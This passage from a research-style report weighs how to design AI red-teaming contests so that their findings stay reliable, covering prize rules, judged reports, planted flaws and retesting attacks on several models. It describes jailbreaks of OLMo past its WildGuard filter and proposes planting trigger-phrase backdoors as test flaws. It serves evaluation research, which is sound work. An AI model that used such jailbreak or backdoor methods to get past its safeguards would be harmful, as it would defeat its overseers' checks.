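An organiser who knows a test's error rates can estimate how common sharing is without accusing anyone. In the main example, the test flags 6.5% of participants. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate, then dividing by the difference between the 80% detection rate and the 5% false-alarm rate, gives the true figure of 2%. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 6%, the same 6.5% flagged would imply that only about 0.7% of participants had shared.

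### What a fair appeal needs

AI red-teaming rules cover appeals about attacks more fully than appeals about cheating. For the 2025 agent challenge, Gray Swan described an appeal process for rejected breaks but none for participants accused of sharing. GSMA's decisions on judging and prizes are final, and it will not correspond about them.

Other contests let accused teams respond before disqualifying them. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes a contest in which teams trained AI agents to play Minecraft. The organisers planned to inspect the top teams' code and rerun the training to check that it produced similar agents. If they found a problem, they would contact the team, and would remove it from the final results only if its appeal failed. By contrast, RITSEC's organisers immediately disqualified teams that submitted a made-up flag of the kind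 AI models tend to guess, and asked questions only if a team appealed.

About 20 teams appealed to RITSEC against disqualification, and one succeeded. This doesn't show how often the organisers were right, because most disqualified teams never appealed, and some of those may have been innocent but thought an appeal wasn't worth the trouble. The organisers also appear to have judged the appeals themselves.

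A participant accused of sharing needs to know which attack is disputed and what it supposedly matches. Otherwise she can't point to the public post she adapted or the old chat in which she first tried the idea. Showing her the matching attack may reveal another participant's finding, so the organisers might have to show only the overlapping passages or wait until the contest has closed. They should hold back the disputed prize money in the meantime, since it is hard to recover once paid. Someone who didn't make the accusation should decide any appeal.

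The organisers also have to establish what each person did. If Ana's attack matches Ben's, they can't tell from the match alone who wrote it, whether one of them deliberately passed it on, or whether both got it from somebody else. Even if Ben copied it from Ana, she may have left it on a shared screen by accident.

In team contests, honest members can also lose their prize because a teammate cheated. Some RITSEC teams discovered during their appeals that a few members had used AI and lied to their teammates about it. BYUCTF's organisers kept their list of banned teams private for a similar reason, though one organiser offered to discuss some of the teams with people who run other large contests.

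## Which competition designs keep the information reliable?

Organisers can rarely prove that someone shared or withheld an attack, so they need designs that work even when nobody is caught. Some designs make sharing or withholding less profitable, while others produce separate evidence that depends less on what participants choose to submit. Hardly any have been properly tested in AI red-teaming, so most of the evidence about them comes from theory or other kinds of contest. That may change, since CAISI plans to use data from the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena to advise on the design of later competitions.

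### Prize formulas

The halving rule removes the gain from swapping attacks, but it also cuts the pay of people who find the same flaw independently. If a flaw pays $100 to a sole finder and ten people find it, each gets about 20 cents.

This affects what participants report. Suppose Ana has two attacks and 20 rivals, each with a 30% chance of finding and submitting the easy attack and a 2% chance of finding and submitting the hard one. Ana can expect about $4 for the easy attack and $82 for the hard one, so she may not bother to submit the easy one. If others do the same, the organisers will get few reports of the flaw that a real attacker would probably find first, and they will lose a measure of how easy it is to find.

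Adding a small fixed fee for each report to the halved prize would encourage people to report common flaws. With a $100 prize and a $2 fee, a sole finder gets $102 and two finders get $52 each. If two people with one unique finding each swap them, each earns $104 instead of $102. That $2 gain is too little to tempt most people, although someone with 100 findings could make an extra $200 by reporting them again from a second account.

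No AI red-teaming competition appears to have used the halving rule, and ordinary contests reduce scores by much less. LLMail-Inject cut scores by 15% for each extra team. SHEcurity CTF, a 2026 capture-the-flag contest, takes ten points off a 500-point challenge for each additional solver. If two teams had each solved a different challenge that no one else had, swapping solutions would raise each team's total from 500 points to 980.

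Speed bonuses give people a reason to report early, but they can also encourage a rush when scoring opens, which is why SaTML's organisers changed theirs. SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Slight scoring change, other reminders* (2024) attributes the incentive to rush to the large number of easy defences. Speed bonuses probably work better on hard targets, which few teams can break in the opening minutes.

### Paying for judged reports

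An organiser can pay for evidence of a wider problem instead of counting breaks. The second Generative Red Team challenge did this in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants produced 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, protected by a separate safety filter called WildGuard. Participants had to show that OLMo's behaviour contradicted its model card, the document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* explains that they had to show their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, so one bad answer wasn't enough.

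The procedure had four steps:

1. Participants tested the model through a website or with their own code, and the system recorded every prompt and answer.
2. They wrote a report arguing that the results contradicted the model card.
3. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, checked the report in stages, giving it a full review only if it passed the quicker checks.
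4. The panel paid for the report, rejected it or sent it back with advice. Accepted reports could lead to changes in the model card.

The panel sent most reports back at the first check, usually because they showed a single example of a known kind of failure. The complete log also made it harder for participants to report only the prompts that worked. The panel represented the developer, so it had an interest in the outcome, but AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* promised independent experts to mediate disputes.

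This format should make copying less profitable. According to AI Village's *Rubric*, the judges considered whether published tests already covered the behaviour and demanded stronger proof if they did. Once the developer has corrected the model card, a second report of the same problem requires no further correction. But McGregor and colleagues didn't measure copying, so the event doesn't show how well this works.

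According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the organisers raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 after half a day and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that violated the model card. They then rejudged all the earlier reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. After that, they excluded jailbreaks from the $50 bounty because participants could mass-produce them.

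The small bounties kept people involved. One security engineer began with single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. He later won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend paying for systematic flaws and giving single examples limited recognition.

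Judges can improve a finding by asking for more evidence, as another winner's account shows. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes on CSET's website how he asked OLMo about laws that didn't exist and the model confidently summarised them. He submitted a report with eight prompts, and the judges told him he needed 20. He wrote 12 more and won the grand prize for the best single submission, and the developer added a warning about professional advice to the model card. In a contest that pays for one break per model and target behaviour, he would have had no reason to write more prompts after the first one that worked.

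The main drawback of human judging is the labour it takes. The first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena received 67,634 submissions, which would have taken human judges about 17,000 hours at 15 minutes each. Judges also need specialist knowledge, such as law or chemistry. The DEF CON panel restricted reports to English on the second day because it had trouble assessing those in Japanese and Korean.

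Judged reports are also a poor basis for comparing models. The panel's standards changed during the event, so even the numbers of accepted reports on the two days aren't comparable. The set-up itself made jailbreaks easier, because when WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. The panel discovered this only while processing reports. Many of the jailbreaks therefore revealed a weakness in how the organisers had connected the two models.

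AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* compares the event with its 2023 predecessor, which awarded points for single successes. The 2023 event found no unknown flaws, while the later one found new kinds of failure. Developers found both events' results hard to use on a large scale. The comparison is the organisers' own, and the events used different models and participants, but it supports using judged reports to discover new flaws.

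### Letting participants share

Organisers can let people who want to cooperate register as a team, as LLMail-Inject did. They then know whose attempts are related and can treat each team's attempts as one group when they calculate a margin of error. Teams can still secretly help each other, and a team of five can put in far more work than one person.

Competitions can also let participants share tools but not attacks. SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF offered to circulate code and other resources and credit their authors, and it announced that a participant had made a spreadsheet template for the practice phase. It forbade sharing exact attack methods or secrets. Sharing tools saves participants some technical work and keeps their findings mostly independent, though organisers have to decide when a tool reveals an attack.

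A bolder option is to publish the attacks themselves during the contest. The best evidence comes from an experiment on TopCoder, a programming competition website, reported in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015). The 733 people who signed up had two weeks to write software for annotating genetic sequences. Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided them into three similarly skilled groups of 244 or 245.

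In one group, solutions stayed secret until the end, and the entrants with the five best each week shared $1,000. In another, everyone could read each solution as soon as its author submitted it. Half of that group's prize money went to the entrants with the five best solutions, and the other half to people whose earlier work those entrants credited. The third group kept solutions secret for the first week and published them in the second.

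| Result | Secret throughout | Secret, then open | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Secrecy brought in more people and more ideas. Participants in the secret group also reported working an average of 14.1 hours, compared with 10.0 in the open group, though only 60% answered the survey. But the open group produced the best solution. Of its 33 active participants, 30 read other people's work, looking at about 34 solutions each, and they tended to build on approaches that already scored well. This helped the leaders more than the typical participant, who scored no better than the typical participant in the secret group.

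Boudreau and Lakhani ran each version only once, so luck may explain some of the differences. They warn that the open group's better result may not apply elsewhere, and put more weight on the trade-off between effort and reuse. The mixed group's results support that trade-off, since they fell between those of the other groups on every measure in the table except the median score.

The trade-off matters for red-teaming because developers may want different things from a contest. A developer who wants to know whether anyone can break a very robust model needs one excellent attack, and participants may find it sooner if they can build on each other's work. A developer who wants a list of different flaws may learn more from 27 approaches than from 19. Innovation Growth Lab concludes from the experiment that openness is probably more useful when an effective solution already exists, and secrecy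 when none does. In a red-teaming contest, that would mean keeping attempts secret until somebody breaks a model, then publishing the attack so that others can look for variations.

Publishing midway also gives competitors a reason to wait. If Ana submits an attack in the first week, her rivals can copy it in the second, so she may prefer to hold it until just before the contest closes. Weekly prizes, which the TopCoder contest had, reduce this incentive.

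Credit for reuse, like bonuses for helping a rival, is easy to fake when winners lose nothing by giving it, and on TopCoder they lost nothing. The website recorded which solutions each person opened, and organisers could use such a record to reject credit for work the winner never looked at. But a winner could open a friend's solution just to make the credit look genuine.

Published attacks can also leak, so organisers should probably publish them midway only when the target behaviour is harmless.

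### Scoreboards, frozen models and carried-over scores

Delaying the public scoreboard has the same effect as the scoreboard freezes in capture-the-flag contests, but the effect lasts longer. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) announced a live scoreboard throughout the event. An organiser could instead show participants their own results immediately and publish the full standings only at the end of each wave.

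A delay would give participants less to guide their choice of targets, an objection raised by rCTF's developers, and some might lose interest. TopCoder insisted on showing live scores even in Boudreau and Lakhani's secret group. Nobody seems to have tested whether a delay leads red-teamers to submit sooner, and the theory of hidden successes covers how hard contestants work, not when they submit.

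The closing date shouldn't depend on submissions. Microsoft reserved the right to extend LLMail-Inject if at least 10% of the 40 levels (four levels) had been solved by fewer than four teams. If exactly four levels fell short, a team that wanted more time would have had a reason to hold back a solution that made it the fourth team to solve one of them. A fixed date avoids this. A random closing time within the last day would also make it riskier to save attacks for the final minutes.

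Freezing the models removes the risk that an attack stops working during the contest. A developer can still protect the public by fixing the released version while participants attack an unchanged copy. Freezing also makes early and late attempts easier to compare, because they target the same model. But it doesn't stop anyone from saving an attack for the next contest.

In a contest with several stages, carrying over enough of each person's score removes the reason to save attacks for the last stage, but it puts people who join late at a disadvantage. Debono makes this complaint in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* about hacking contests in which points build up over time, and suggests counting only a player's best rounds or making later rounds worth more. In red-teaming, either change could bring withholding back. If only the best rounds count, an attack used in a poor round is wasted, and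 if later rounds are worth more, everyone has a reason to save attacks for them. A separate prize for latecomers would be safer. Knockout contests have all of these problems and also lose about two-thirds of the testing effort.

### Planted flaws

Organisers can check how thorough a contest was by planting known flaws. In ordinary software, this may take only a few changed lines of code. In an AI contest, an organiser could weaken one rule in a safety filter or train a copy of the model to misbehave in response to a particular phrase.

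Suppose the organisers plant 20 flaws, and participants report 12 of them (60%) along with 90 real ones. If participants are equally good at finding and reporting both kinds, the 90 are also 60% of the real flaws. There would then be 150 real flaws, with 60 still unreported.

With only 20 planted flaws, luck has a large effect. The 95% range around 60% is about 39% to 78%, so the total could be from about 115 to 230.

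A more serious problem is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. If participants find all ten easy planted flaws but only two of the ten hard ones, they have found 60% of the planted flaws. But if most real flaws are as difficult as the hard planted ones, participants may have found only about 20% of the real flaws. Organisers should therefore plant flaws of varying difficulty and report the results for each level separately, though they can't be sure that the flaws they consider hard are as difficult to find as real ones.

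Withholding can also make the estimate too optimistic. A planted flaw exists only in the contest, so a participant who recognises it has no reason to save it for another buyer. Suppose participants find 60% of the planted flaws and 60% of the real ones, then report all the planted flaws they found but only half of the real ones. The estimate would still be 60%, but the organisers would have received only 30% of the real flaws.

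Planted flaws offer a rare way to measure withholding. Because the organisers know what a success looks like, they can search for it in every chat, including those never submitted. If participants triggered 16 planted flaws and reported 12, a quarter went unreported. Some participants may not have noticed their success, though the real rate of withholding may also be higher. This is still better evidence than organisers usually have.

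*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes planting flaws for another purpose, to attract more people to a bug bounty. In its model, each person compares the expected prize with the cost of searching. A planted bug certainly exists and the organiser can make it easy to find, so it offers a more reliable reward than a real bug, which may not exist. People who come for the planted bug may also find the real one. The paper proves that one planted bug is enough to get the whole benefit.

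In one of their examples, scaled up to realistic amounts, there are two potential searchers, whose costs lie anywhere between $0 and $1,000. There is a 50% chance that a real bug exists, and anyone who searches has a 50% chance of finding it if so. Finding it is worth $2,000 to the organiser. If the organiser offers its whole $500 budget for the real bug, each person has about a 12% chance of taking part. If it instead offers about $340 for the real bug and $160 for a planted one that every searcher finds, that chance rises to 22%. The organiser's chance of learning about a real bug then increases from about 6% to 10.5%, and its average profit from $88 to $111.

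In this example, planting a bug stops helping once the budget exceeds about $940, because the prize for the real bug can then attract enough people by itself. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate how many real bugs a contest has missed.

If planted flaws pay less than real ones, participants need proof that the organisers aren't relabelling real flaws as planted to save money. Gersbach and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment. Before the contest, the organisers publish a code computed from a description of the planted flaw. The code reveals nothing about the flaw, but it will no longer match if the organisers change the description. The organisers could use a notary instead.

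They also suggest giving review priority to people who have found a planted flaw, since fewer than a quarter of reports on major bounty platforms are valid. In a red-teaming contest, this would give participants a new reason to share findings, because a friend could submit a copied planted flaw to get faster reviews.

### Retesting every attack on every model

After the contest, organisers can partly correct for uneven effort by running all the collected attacks on every model with the same settings. Dziemian and colleagues did this with a sample of successful attacks in their transfer tests. The models ranked in roughly the same order as in the contest, but some of the gaps between them changed considerably.

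Organisers should run each attack several times and report its average success rate and whether it ever worked. When Dziemian and colleagues retried successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. An attack that works half the time can easily fail a single run, but it has a 97% chance of working at least once in five. The original retest took about 39,000 runs across 15 models, so running each attack five times would take about 196,000, which requires a lot of computing but no extra participants.

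The choice of attacks also affects the result. Suppose a model falls to 10% of 344 attacks from weak models and 60% of 44 attacks from a robust one. The combined rate is about 16%, but giving both groups equal weight makes it 35%. Both figures are correct, but the combined rate describes this particular collection, while equal weighting keeps the number of attacks in each group from deciding the score. Removing near-copies before calculating either rate would also limit the effect of sharing.

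Retesting is especially useful for measuring change, because an old and a new model can face the same attacks. In the sample, 45% of the attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, since 344 of the attacks were included because they had already succeeded against it. But the newer model was still better at resisting these attacks. Even if all 344 had worked again, about 37% of the others would have succeeded against the older model, compared with at most 18% against the newer one.

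A model that resists attacks from an earlier contest may still be vulnerable to new ones, because the participants never had a chance to adapt to it. Developers can also train on a known set of attacks, so a better score may mean only that they blocked those attacks. Organisers can limit this by keeping some attacks private. Developers in the first Arena didn't receive the attacks on their competitors' closed models, so those attacks could serve as an unseen test. Retesting can't recover attacks that participants never submitted, though organisers could look for some in the chat logs.

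### A separate paid panel

Organisers can compare models more fairly by hiring a panel of testers and paying them for their time. Each tester works alone, spends the same number of hours on every model and tries the same target behaviours in a random order. Because pay doesn't depend on results, swapping attacks wouldn't earn the testers more. The rules would be easier to enforce if everyone worked in the same building, which is partly why Debono recommends on-site events for hacking contests.

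A panel of 20 people who each spent five hours on each of four models would work 400 hours. At $100 an hour, the panel would cost $40,000, the same as the prize pool of the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Suppose each person tries to elicit 20 target behaviours from every model, and the difference between two models in the share of behaviours elicited has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across people. The average difference would then have a margin of error of about 7 points. The panel could confirm a large gap between two models, but couldn't tell which of two similar models is more robust.

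The panel can also help estimate how many flaws the open contest has missed. If the panel finds 40 flaws and contest participants have already reported 30 of them, the contest has found about 75% of the flaws the panel was able to find. Sharing between participants doesn't distort this estimate the way it distorts the overlap between two participants' findings, because the organisers compare the panel with the contest as a whole. The comparison is only reliable if the panel hasn't seen the contest's attacks, and both groups may still miss the same hard flaws.

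Panel members paid by the hour have less reason to keep trying after an hour of failures, and one who finds a valuable attack could still save it for a bounty. A panel also leaves out people whom nobody would think to hire. It works best as a small addition to an open contest.

### Matching designs to purposes

| Design | Discovery of new flaws | Comparison between models | Trend over time |
|---|---|---|---|
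| Halving rule | Rewards rare flaws but discourages reports of common ones | Removes the gain from swaps but hides how easy flaws are to find | Usable if the formula stays the same |
| Judged reports | Strong, but needs many expert hours | Weak, because standards can shift | Weak for the same reason |
| Registered teams | Helps people combine skills | Good only if teams put in similar effort | Team sizes must stay similar |
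| Publishing attacks midway | Helps refine the best attacks but may reduce variety | Only results from before publication are independent | Needs the same timetable each time |
| Delayed scoreboard | May bring earlier reports but hides which targets are solvable | Removes some reasons to withhold | Little direct effect |
| Frozen models | Removes one reason to wait | Strong, since all attempts face the same version | Each frozen version can serve as a reference |
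| Carried-over scores | Brings earlier reports but puts latecomers off | Reduces saving between stages | Little direct effect |
| Planted flaws | May attract participants but takes up some of their time | Can show uneven effort if equally hard on each model | Can show whether searches became more thorough |
| Retesting all attacks | Shows which attacks work widely but finds few new ones | Strong if the set is balanced | Strong for old attacks, silent on new ones |
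| Independent paid panel | Limited by its size and range of skills | Strong for large gaps | Strong if the panel and tasks stay similar |

The designs conflict because sharing can help participants find flaws, but comparison requires independent attempts. New target behaviours may reveal new flaws but make success rates harder to compare over time. Developers also want to fix flaws quickly, while a fair comparison requires models that stay the same.

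An organiser that wants all three kinds of information can collect them in stages. In the first week, participants could work alone on frozen models, with prizes for that week, and the organiser would use the results for comparison. In the second week, participants could read and build on the first week's attacks, with credit for reuse, and the organiser would exclude those results from the comparison. Afterwards, the organiser could run both weeks' attacks on the old models and their successors to measure the trend. An organiser with little money should start with the retest, because it has already paid for the attacks.
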